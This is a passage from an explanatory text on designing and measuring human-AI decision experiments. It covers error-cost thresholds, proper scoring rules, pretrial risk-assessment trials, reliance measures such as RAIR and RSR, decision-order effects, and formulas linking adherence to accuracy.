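### Error costs and the threshold for acting

The scoring rule is easy to leave out because accuracy seems like an obvious goal. But it decides how sure a person should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability of re-arrest, *a* the cost of wrongly predicting it, and *b* the cost of missing it. Predicting re-arrest costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average, and predicting no re-arrest costs *pb*. A rational person therefore predicts re-arrest only when

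*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

In the repaired example, the probability of re-arrest is 60% when the software predicts it and 14% when the software does not. The best answers depend entirely on the costs:

| Cost of errors | Threshold | Software predicts re-arrest (60%) | Software predicts no re-arrest (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm costs twice as much as a missed re-arrest | 67% | Answer "no" | Answer "no" |
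| Both cost the same | 50% | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
| A missed re-arrest costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 10% | Answer "yes" | Answer "yes" |

A participant who overrides every prediction of re-arrest makes the best possible decisions in the top row but poor ones in the middle row. In the top and bottom rows, the best answer is the same whatever the software predicts, so its advice cannot improve the decision. An experiment that weights errors as in either of those rows could not show that people make good use of advice. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating a rational agent before collecting data, which would reveal this problem.

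Rewards for correct answers also shift the threshold. In one version of the flight example, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late, while not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. With these payoffs, booking is the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. If the chance is 40%, the flight will probably be on time, but not booking is still the better choice. A researcher who scored only whether people booked the flights that left on time would count many good decisions as errors.

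### What a bonus tells participants

A fixed bonus for each correct answer makes both kinds of error cost participants the same amount, so the problem is well defined and the best strategy is to predict re-arrest when its probability is above 50%. If the researchers then treat missed re-arrests as the more serious error in their analysis, they penalise participants for doing what the bonus paid them to do. With flat pay and no stated scoring rule, participants have to guess which errors matter. Hullman and colleagues found flat pay in 14 of the 39 studies.

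An equal bonus can also misrepresent the decision the study is meant to model. Judges may regard an unnecessary detention and a crime by a released defendant as very different harms, and people disagree about which is worse. An experiment with equal bonuses can still show how well participants solve the problem it sets them. To draw conclusions about judges, the researchers would have to weight the two errors in a way that judges recognise, or repeat the experiment with several weightings.

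The amount of money at stake also matters. With the repaired instructions, someone who ignores the software and always answers "no" loses $6.00 over 100 cases, and someone who always follows it loses $4.60. Over a session of 20 cases, following the software instead of ignoring it saves 28 cents. If participants give the software little attention, the reason may only be that using it saves them so little.

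Researchers can avoid committing to one weighting of the two kinds of error by asking for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for re-arrest and 0 for none. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. With the unsquared difference as the penalty, that person would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating. With honest probabilities, researchers can work out afterwards what each participant should have decided under any weighting of the errors. Participants may find such rules hard to understand, so the instructions need testing.

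A task can be poorly designed even when its instructions are complete. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which participants decide whether to vote and receive 25 cents if their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and doesn't affect the simulated result, so neither choice is better. Charging 25 cents to vote would create a best answer, but anyone who understood the simulation would never vote, so the study would measure confusion about the instructions instead of the quality of the forecast display.

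### When the right answer is disputed or missing

The scoring rule requires a correct answer, which is often unclear in criminal justice. A re-arrest records what the police did, and some people commit crimes without being caught. The correct answer also depends on which outcome is measured. If a released defendant misses a court date but commits no new crime, his release was a mistake only if the measure includes court attendance.

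Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out a deeper difficulty, that the right decision depends on what would happen under each option. They consider a judge who must either release a defendant without a deposit or set *cash bail*, a sum the defendant has to pay to go free, and they distinguish four kinds of defendant:

| | No re-arrest if given cash bail | Re-arrest if given cash bail |
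|---|---|---|
| **No re-arrest if released** | Safe | Backlash |
| **Re-arrest if released** | Preventable | Hopeless |

"Preventable" defendants would be re-arrested if released but not if given bail, while "hopeless" defendants would be re-arrested either way. If researchers consider only what would happen after release, they would count bail as the correct decision for both groups, although it changes nothing for the hopeless ones. Nobody can observe which group a particular defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one of the two decisions.

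This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes researchers can observe. They can't observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a new crime if released, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Laboratory studies usually avoid this problem by using only past cases with a known outcome. Participants then see only defendants whom a judge considered safe enough to release, so their performance may not carry over to defendants who were detained. The instructions should describe this selection, as the repaired instructions above do, because it affects the base rate.

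### A randomised trial with judges

Random assignment can partly make up for the missing outcomes, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. For a random subset of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

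The method defines a correct decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. A *false negative* is a release followed by misconduct, and a *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would not have committed misconduct. Researchers can count only the false negatives, but they can work out how the recommendations change the number of false positives, as a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases in each group shows.

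| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then misconduct | 140 | 110 |
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 550 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on release unknown | 300 | 340 |

Because assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The judge with recommendations released 10 fewer of them, so 10 more must have received unnecessary bail. False negatives fell by 30 and false positives rose by 10, so there were 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, although the total number of false positives in each group is still unknown. If one unnecessary bail is more than three times as bad as one release followed by misconduct, the recommendations did more harm than good.

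The calculation requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it. The calculation also requires that judges not carry over what they learn from one case to another. The researchers analysed only first arrests to make this more plausible.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the counts in a preprint with the same title. It covers 1,891 cases.

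| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Cash bail against a recommended bond | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |
| Bond against recommended cash bail | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Cash bail in total | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |

Judges agreed with 70% of the recommendations they had not seen, and seeing the recommendations raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. Seeing them did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions, or of either kind of error, for any of the three risks. If judges had followed the PSA automatically, they would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than they did. The researchers analysed interim data and describe the results as an illustration of their method, so these are not the trial's final findings.

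An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

In a sister trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, judges were harsher than the PSA. Figures from Imai and colleagues imply that judges released about 18% of defendants without requiring cash bail when they did not see the PSA and about 24% when they did. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad one considers cash bail to be. The worse one assumes it is, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA.

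Neither trial tested explanations on their own. In Utah, the PSA report included the facts behind each score, so judges received both the advice and those facts, or neither. The trials are still relevant because an explanation can improve decisions only if judges give the advice some consideration, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that risk assessments have at most modest effects on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions.

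### Must an experiment tell people more than a judge would know?

Real decision-makers rarely have the information that Hullman and colleagues ask for. A judge has no agreed measure of the harm done by an unnecessary detention and may not know how often the software is wrong. An experiment that gives participants both could end up measuring how well they apply a formula instead of how well they decide without one, which is the skill that matters in court.

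Hullman and colleagues reply that vague instructions do not make a laboratory task more like a courtroom. A judge has goals and beliefs, even if nobody has written them down, but an online participant does not acquire them by reading a defendant's file. Participants fill the gaps with guesses, and differences between their guesses then look like differences in decision quality. Similarly, if a study relies on participants' background knowledge, only those whose beliefs happen to match the researchers' data can score well.

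If a study is about that background knowledge, researchers can record each participant's initial decision and treat the task as a choice between that decision and the AI's. They can also interview practitioners about how they weigh the errors, then give those weights to participants in a later experiment.

The reply is convincing for claims that people decided badly, but many useful findings don't depend on such a claim. A randomised comparison can show a court whether explanations change how often judges set cash bail, without specifying how bad each kind of error is. The pretrial trials also evaluated the decisions, although the judges received no scoring rule. The researchers compared decisions made with and without the PSA under a range of assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. This can show which assumptions would favour giving judges the PSA, but not that any judge reasoned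 badly.

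## How are reliance and overriding counted?

To judge whether people relied on an AI too much, researchers first have to count how often people relied on it. Experiments use at least eight measures of reliance, and the same set of decisions can score 81% on one and 53% on another.

### One reviewer, 100 applications

Suppose a loan reviewer decides 100 applications with an AI's advice in a two-stage protocol.

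| Who was right at first | Cases | What the reviewer did next | Final decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | Kept her answer in all 45 | 45 |
| Only the AI | 25 | Switched to the AI's answer in 15, kept her own in 10 | 15 |
| Only the reviewer | 15 | Kept her own answer in 9, switched to the AI's in 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 15 | Kept her answer in all 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **69** |

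Her accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, just below the 70% the AI would have scored alone. Because there are only two possible answers, she and the AI initially agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They initially disagree in the other 40 cases.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 81 ÷ 100 = 81% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 21 ÷ 40 = 53% |
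| Over-reliance by final decision | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% |
| Under-reliance by final decision | Correct recommendations overridden ÷ all correct recommendations | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a correct recommendation ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct initial decisions kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 9 ÷ 15 = 60% |
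| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Correct final decisions after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |

The agreement fraction, or overall rate of adherence, is easy to compute, but in 60 of those 81 cases the reviewer had chosen the same answer as the AI before she saw any advice.

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she gave up her own answer for the AI's. It counts switches to correct and wrong recommendations alike. Raees and Papangelis list formulas for most of these measures in their 2026 review. They describe the switch fraction in the text as a percentage of decisions, but their formula divides by initial disagreements. Dividing by all 100 decisions would give 21% instead of 53%.

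*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAIR and RSR, which separate disagreements between the person and the AI by who was right. The two measures moved in opposite directions in the loan experiment by He and colleagues.

The two measures also show why the reviewer fell short of the AI. Compared with following every recommendation, she gained 9 correct decisions by keeping her own answer when the AI was wrong (60% of 15) and lost 10 by keeping it when the AI was right (40% of 25). Schemmer and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If nothing changes in the cases of initial agreement, a person with advice beats the AI alone only when

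RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

Accuracy after initial disagreement combines RAIR and RSR into one number, so blind adherence to the AI can score well. Someone who switched to the AI's answer in all 40 disagreements would be right in 25 of them, or 63%, and would score higher than the reviewer. Reporting RAIR (100%) and RSR (0%) separately would show that this person always switched.

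### Measuring reliance on a number

When people give a number instead of choosing an option, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the recommendation, divided by the distance between the two. An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people moved all the way and the rest didn't move. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the recommendation, and unstable when the two are close. For example, if a person first estimates 30%, the AI recommends 31%, and the person then changes their estimate to 35%, the weight is 5.

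For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the weight of advice after a disagreement is 1 for a switch and 0 for a kept answer, so its average is the switch fraction. Even so, the same people can appear to rely heavily on advice when they give estimates and hardly at all when they give yes-or-no answers. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 people recruited online to predict whether police would re-arrest offenders within three years. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction for each offender, with help from a risk-assessment tool. The researchers excluded cases within five percentage points of the tool's estimate from the weight of advice. Participants moved their probabilities substantially towards the tool's but rarely changed a yes-or-no prediction to match it.

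One reason is that participants often predicted re-arrest even when they estimated its probability at well below 50%. They answered "yes" for 59% of offenders, although their estimates averaged 50%. The tool's estimates averaged 42%, and it was counted as predicting re-arrest for 30% of offenders. Participants saw only the tool's probability, not a yes-or-no prediction, so some may not have realised that they disagreed with it. Their low rate of switching therefore does not show that they ignored the tool.

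### Why 21 out of 30 overstates the AI's influence

The AI was wrong about 30 of the loan applicants, and the reviewer's final decision matched it for 21 of them. This over-reliance rate of 70% overstates how often the AI misled her, because in 15 of the 21 cases she had given the same wrong answer before she saw the advice. The AI changed her mind in only the other 6 cases. That is 40% of the 15 cases in which she started out right, or 100% minus her RSR.

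(The switch fraction also has 21 on top, but for a different set of cases. The reviewer switched to 15 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones, so the two counts share only those 6.)

By contrast, the under-reliance rate of 14% is misleadingly low, mainly because she had already reached the right answer on her own in 45 of the 70 cases where the AI was correct. She rejected the AI's advice in 10 of the 25 cases where she needed it, which is also 40%. When she and the AI disagreed, she therefore made the wrong choice equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, although her final decisions alone make her appear to trust it far too readily.

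Final decisions alone cannot show whether the advice had any influence. A second reviewer who ignores the AI could happen to make the same 100 final decisions. His over-reliance would also be 21 out of 30, but his RAIR would be 0% and his RSR 100%.

Researchers also divide by different totals. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct initial decisions that the advice turned into wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. For the first reviewer, that is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Depending on the formula, the same person's "over-reliance" can be 70%, 40% or 15%.

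Counting by final decision is still useful because it includes all 21 applicants who received a wrong decision that the AI had also recommended. The outcome for them is the same whether the reviewer made the error before or after seeing the advice. The advice may also have affected the 15 cases where the reviewer's initial answer and the AI's recommendation were both wrong, since an unsure reviewer might have checked the file again if the AI had disagreed with her. RAIR and RSR leave out any such effect because they include only cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed.

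The "over" in over-reliance also implies that there is a right amount, which none of these counts establishes.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

The three schemes that Raees and Papangelis found for classifying decisions correspond to three views of appropriate reliance. The table lists the eight possible sequences of initial decision, advice and final decision, with each sequence's label under each view and its count among the reviewer's 100 cases.

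| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
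| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

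Researchers who take the *traditional view* consider only the advice and the final decision. They call reliance appropriate whenever the final decision is right, so the reviewer's rate of appropriate reliance is 69 out of 100, the same as her accuracy.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the *appropriateness view*, which uses two measures, RAIR and RSR. These measures leave out the four sequences in which the person and the AI agree at first, including those where the person then changes their answer. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word for such a change. This view describes the AI's influence more precisely, but it uses only 40 of the reviewer's 100 cases.

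The *dominance view*, which Raees and Papangelis attribute to a 2023 paper by Cabitza and colleagues, keeps all eight sequences and concerns whether the technology's influence helps or harms. "Over-reliance" here covers any switch to the AI's answer, even one that corrects the person's mistake. A designer who misunderstood the term could remove an explanation for increasing "over-reliance" when it had increased beneficial switches.

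None of the three views depends on whether the explanation was correct. An AI can give a correct recommendation with a faulty explanation, or the reverse. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of the appropriateness view, by Morrison and colleagues, that counts these cases separately. The distinction matters in a study of explanations because a reviewer who rejects a correct recommendation after noticing a faulty explanation has made a different kind of mistake from one who rejects it without reading the explanation.

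### What 22 studies measured

In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the traditional and appropriateness views were equally common, with ten studies each. Two studies took the dominance view. Most studies reported several measures:

| Measure | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
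| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 (the review's own list names 7) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Five of the studies reported over-reliance without under-reliance, so their over-reliance figures do not show whether people also rejected more correct advice.

These studies probably measured reliance more carefully than most. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and found 729 results, but they excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. The counts therefore show how researchers measure appropriate reliance when they set out to do so. One of the two reviewers did the initial coding, so some borderline classifications may reflect one person's judgement.

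Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on standard measures, and suggest basing them on cases where only the person or only the AI is right at first. This is a sensible basis for studying influence, but a study of what happens to applicants would also need the cases where both are right or both are wrong at first.

### Explanations and the two kinds of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues used RAIR and RSR to test explanations on 200 people, later excluding one. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews with feedback, they judged 16 more without it. For each, they gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The control group of 100 saw only the recommendation. For the other 99, the researchers also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, which they identified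 with LIME. Everyone received €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on about half of them. In a random set of 16 reviews, it would have been wrong on about two. RSR includes only the wrong recommendations where the participant was right at first, so many participants would have had one such case or none.

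| | Recommendation alone | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised RAIR by 9 percentage points (p = 0.05), so participants more often switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong. RSR fell by about 2 points, but this drop was not significant (p = 0.54). Accuracy rose slightly after advice in the explanation group and fell slightly in the control group. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02), but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

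Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would also have lowered RSR significantly. This claim is too strong, because the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. RSR could therefore have fallen by as much as RAIR rose.

They also read the control group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group kept their own answer 70% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong. Since participants mostly kept their first answer either way, a high RSR alone may only show that people are reluctant to change their minds. With explanations, participants kept 69% of their answers when they had been right and 61% when they had been wrong, which is some improvement.

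Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), but participants who reported more trust tended to have higher RAIR and lower RSR. This would follow if people who trust an AI more switch to its answers more often, whether or not the answers are correct.

### What deciding first makes possible, and what it may change

A one-stage study can measure accuracy, the agreement fraction, and over- and under-reliance by final decision. All the other measures require an initial decision, which is the main reason two-stage protocols have become standard. Four of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used a one-stage protocol, and some of those also used a two-stage one.

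Asking for an initial decision may also change how people use the advice. In a one-stage protocol, people may start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In a two-stage protocol, they can anchor on their own first answer instead. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, give several psychological reasons why people might stick to that answer. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, people dislike abandoning something they have worked on, and they tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even if the reversal improved the result.

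Deciding first may also help people notice bad advice, because they have already thought about the case. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they had to decide first. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that their own two-stage protocol contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment, and say that it measures an approximation of real behaviour.

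How much this matters depends on how people will use the software. A two-stage experiment is realistic if a bank plans to make its officers record a decision before they see the recommendation. If the bank plans to show the recommendation together with the application, the experiment tests officers under conditions they won't meet at work.

### Experiments that varied the order

In their re-arrest experiment, Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if people make their own prediction before seeing the tool's estimate. All participants first judged 14 offenders without the tool and learned after each one whether they were right. For the next 25 offenders, 260 participants saw the tool's estimate together with the description. The other 271 made their own prediction first, then saw the estimate and could revise. Only their final predictions counted towards the bonus, but the researchers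 did not tell them this, so that they would take their first predictions seriously.

Fogliato and colleagues found that people who decided before seeing the tool's estimate gave final probabilities significantly closer to it than people who saw it straight away. They had expected the opposite. This may be because asking people the same question twice encourages them to change their answer. The two groups were almost equally accurate.

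The result may not apply to more careful decisions, because the median time per offender was 10 seconds. The 14 practice cases may also have taught both groups to form their own view first. The statistical tests overstate certainty because they treat each participant's predictions as independent, although the researchers partly offset this by requiring p < 0.001.

Initial decisions can also be useful to other researchers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses this experiment in a study on combining independent human and AI judgements. It uses only the participants who decided before seeing the tool's output, because the others never gave an independent answer.

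The order affected experts in the 2022 study as anchoring predicts. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of 40 dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this information with the X-ray, and eight saw it after making a provisional diagnosis.

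| | One-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

("Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

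The agreement fractions in the top row are weak evidence that radiologists relied on the AI. The AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have matched it 89% of the time. When one answer is much more common than the other, agreement is high whether or not anyone takes the advice. The second row is more informative because it covers only the findings that the AI flagged.

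The eight radiologists who decided first changed just 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. Their switch fraction, which counts only the answers that differed from the AI's, was about 5%. Their agreement fraction was still 89%, because they reached most of their agreement with the AI on their own.

The difference in overall agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.04, in a one-sided test), but the study was small. The differences in overall accuracy and the apparent advantage of deciding first when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance. The effect on flagged findings came mainly from those that were not critical to the animal's health. The radiologists marked 67% of flagged critical findings when working in one stage and 65% when working in two. This breakdown was not part of the original plan. Deciding first did not noticeably lengthen the task.

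A third experiment, by Green and Chen in 2019, found that people predicted slightly better when they decided first. The direction of the effect varies between studies, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to compare one-stage results with two-stage results. It is unclear whether explanations work the same way under both protocols, because neither of the experiments by Fogliato's teams tested explanations. A study could test this by randomly assigning both the order and the explanation.

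### Estimating unaided decisions from other people

Researchers can have a separate group decide the same cases without the AI, so that nobody has to decide twice. The Dane County trial of pretrial recommendations used this design and showed that most of the judges' agreement with the recommendations would have occurred without the advice.

Suppose one group of loan reviewers decides the 100 applications without AI, and another decides them in a one-stage protocol with the AI's recommendations. Their average results are:

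| | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cases where the AI is correct | 45 | 60 |
| 30 cases where the AI is wrong | 15 | 9 |

Without advice, reviewers get 25 of the first 70 cases wrong. Advice corrects 15 of these, which gives an estimated RAIR of 60%. Reviewers get 15 of the other 30 cases right without advice and 9 with it, which gives an estimated RSR of 60%. Both estimates match the results for the reviewer in the two-stage protocol, although nobody here decided any case twice.

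The estimate requires random assignment and assumes that advice never drives people away from the recommended answer. If the advice led reviewers to correct 17 mistakes but also to get 2 answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right, the table would look the same, but the true RAIR would be 68%. The method also gives only averages, so it cannot show which reviewers changed their minds or in which cases.

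Schemmer and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which researchers train a model on decisions people made without AI and use it to predict what each participant would have answered. This could give estimates for individual cases, but any errors in the model would carry over into RAIR and RSR.

A group without AI is useful even in a two-stage study, because people may put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) had participants predict risk for 50 criminal defendants. One group never saw the algorithm's assessment, while another made a prediction, saw the assessment and could then revise their prediction. Comparing the first group's predictions with the second group's initial ones would show whether expecting advice makes people less careful. If it does, the initial predictions are worse than unaided ones,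 and the improvement after advice is larger than the AI's real benefit.

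## When accuracy changes, did people judge the advice better?

Suppose a bank's AI gives loan officers recommendations that are right 70% of the time. When the bank adds explanations, the officers' accuracy rises from 62% to 65%. The officers may have become better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, or they may just be following more recommendations, which raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more often than it is wrong. In the second case, the officers are no better at catching the AI's mistakes, and the bank would have gained more by telling them to follow every recommendation.

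### How adherence limits accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how adherence and accuracy constrain each other when a decision has two possible answers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *r* the share of its recommendations that people follow (Acc<sub>AI</sub> and *A* in the paper's notation). Let *x* be correct adherence as a share of all decisions. The other three outcomes then follow:

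- detrimental adherence is *r* − *x*
- detrimental overrides are *a* − *x*
- corrective overrides are 1 − *r* − *a* + *x*

Accuracy is correct adherence plus corrective overrides, or 1 − *r* − *a* + 2*x*. For a given AI and adherence rate, it depends only on *x*.

Accuracy is highest when *x* is as large as possible. Correct adherence cannot exceed the share of recommendations that people follow or the share that are correct, so its maximum is the smaller of *r* and *a*. Accuracy is lowest when people follow wrong recommendations first and correct ones only after the wrong ones run out. If adherence has nothing to do with correctness, people follow the same share *r* of correct and of wrong recommendations, and *x* is *ra*. Substituting these values gives

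- highest accuracy = 1 − |*r* − *a*|
- lowest accuracy = |*r* + *a* − 1|
- accuracy without discernment = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

The paper states the range as three separate cases, which the first two formulas combine. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, they give:

| Adherence | Lowest accuracy | Without discernment | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
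| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When people can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, every ten extra percentage points of adherence to an AI that is right 70% of the time add four points of accuracy. If people had followed ten randomly chosen recommendations that they overrode, on average seven would have been correct and three wrong, so seven decisions would become right and three would become wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same increase in adherence would add eight points of accuracy.

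People with AI advice are more accurate than the AI alone when their corrective overrides outnumber their detrimental ones. Schoeffer and colleagues call this complementarity. It is a weaker condition than complementary performance, which also requires people to beat their own unaided accuracy. Complementarity is possible only if adherence, the share of recommendations people follow, is above 2*a* − 1 and below 100%, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people must follow more than 40% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it, rising to more than 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time.

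In a short experiment, people can also beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a participant follows seven recommendations chosen at random, the participant has an 18% chance of outscoring the AI. Adding more cases doesn't always solve the problem. If the AI is right 60% of the time and a participant follows 95 out of 100 recommendations, again chosen at random, the chance is still 31%.

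A hypothetical example from the paper shows that a rise in accuracy can be misleading. Without explanations, people follow half of the recommendations at random, and the AI is right 70% of the time, so their accuracy is 50%. Two different explanations each raise it to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90% and override only correct recommendations, so they catch none of the AI's mistakes. Without explanations, they caught half of the mistakes, but their accuracy was ten points lower.

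### Separating the volume of reliance from discernment

The simplest safeguard is to report adherence to correct and to wrong recommendations separately. Call these rates *h* and *f*. The loan reviewer from the 100-case example followed 60 of 70 correct recommendations (86%) and 21 of 30 wrong ones (70%). With a little algebra, accuracy splits into a part that depends on how much people follow the AI and a part that depends on discernment:

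accuracy = [(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*r*] + 2*a*(1 − *a*)(*h* − *f*)

The part in square brackets is the accuracy without discernment. For the reviewer, who followed 81% of all recommendations, it is 62.4%. Her discernment added 6.6 percentage points, which brought her accuracy to 69%.

Researchers can apply this to older studies that did not report the two rates. If a paper gives the AI's accuracy, the adherence rate and the final accuracy, then *x* = (accuracy + *r* + *a* − 1) ÷ 2, and the other outcomes follow from it. For the reviewer, *x* is (0.69 + 0.81 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.60, which matches her 60 cases of correct adherence. The method works only for decisions with two possible answers, and rounding in the published figures carries over into the result.

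Schoeffer and colleagues also offer a single score, *Q*, for the quality of reliance. It is 0 if accuracy is the lowest possible at the observed rate of adherence and 1 if it is the highest. The reviewer could have scored anywhere from 51% to 89%, so her *Q* is (69 − 51) ÷ (89 − 51) = 0.47. The paper describes *Q* as independent of the AI's accuracy, *a*, and therefore suitable for comparing studies, but the formula contains *a*. When people follow more recommendations than are correct and can't tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones, their *Q* is 1 − *a*. Two groups equally unable to judge advice would therefore get different scores if one had an AI that was right 70% of the time (*Q* = 0.3) and the other had one that was right 90% of the time (*Q* = 0.1).

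### Sensitivity and criterion

As people follow more advice, both rates approach 100% and the difference between *h* and *f* shrinks, even if people distinguish correct from wrong advice as well as before. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell signal from noise, offers a measure that corrects for this. *Beyond AI advice* applies the theory by treating adherence to correct advice as a hit and adherence to wrong advice as a false alarm.

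In the model, each recommendation leaves a person with a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. Impressions of correct recommendations follow one bell curve, and impressions of wrong ones follow another of the same width, centred lower. The person follows a recommendation when the impression exceeds some cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the position of the cut-off, which reflects how readily the person follows advice in general.

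- sensitivity = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)
- criterion = −½ × [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

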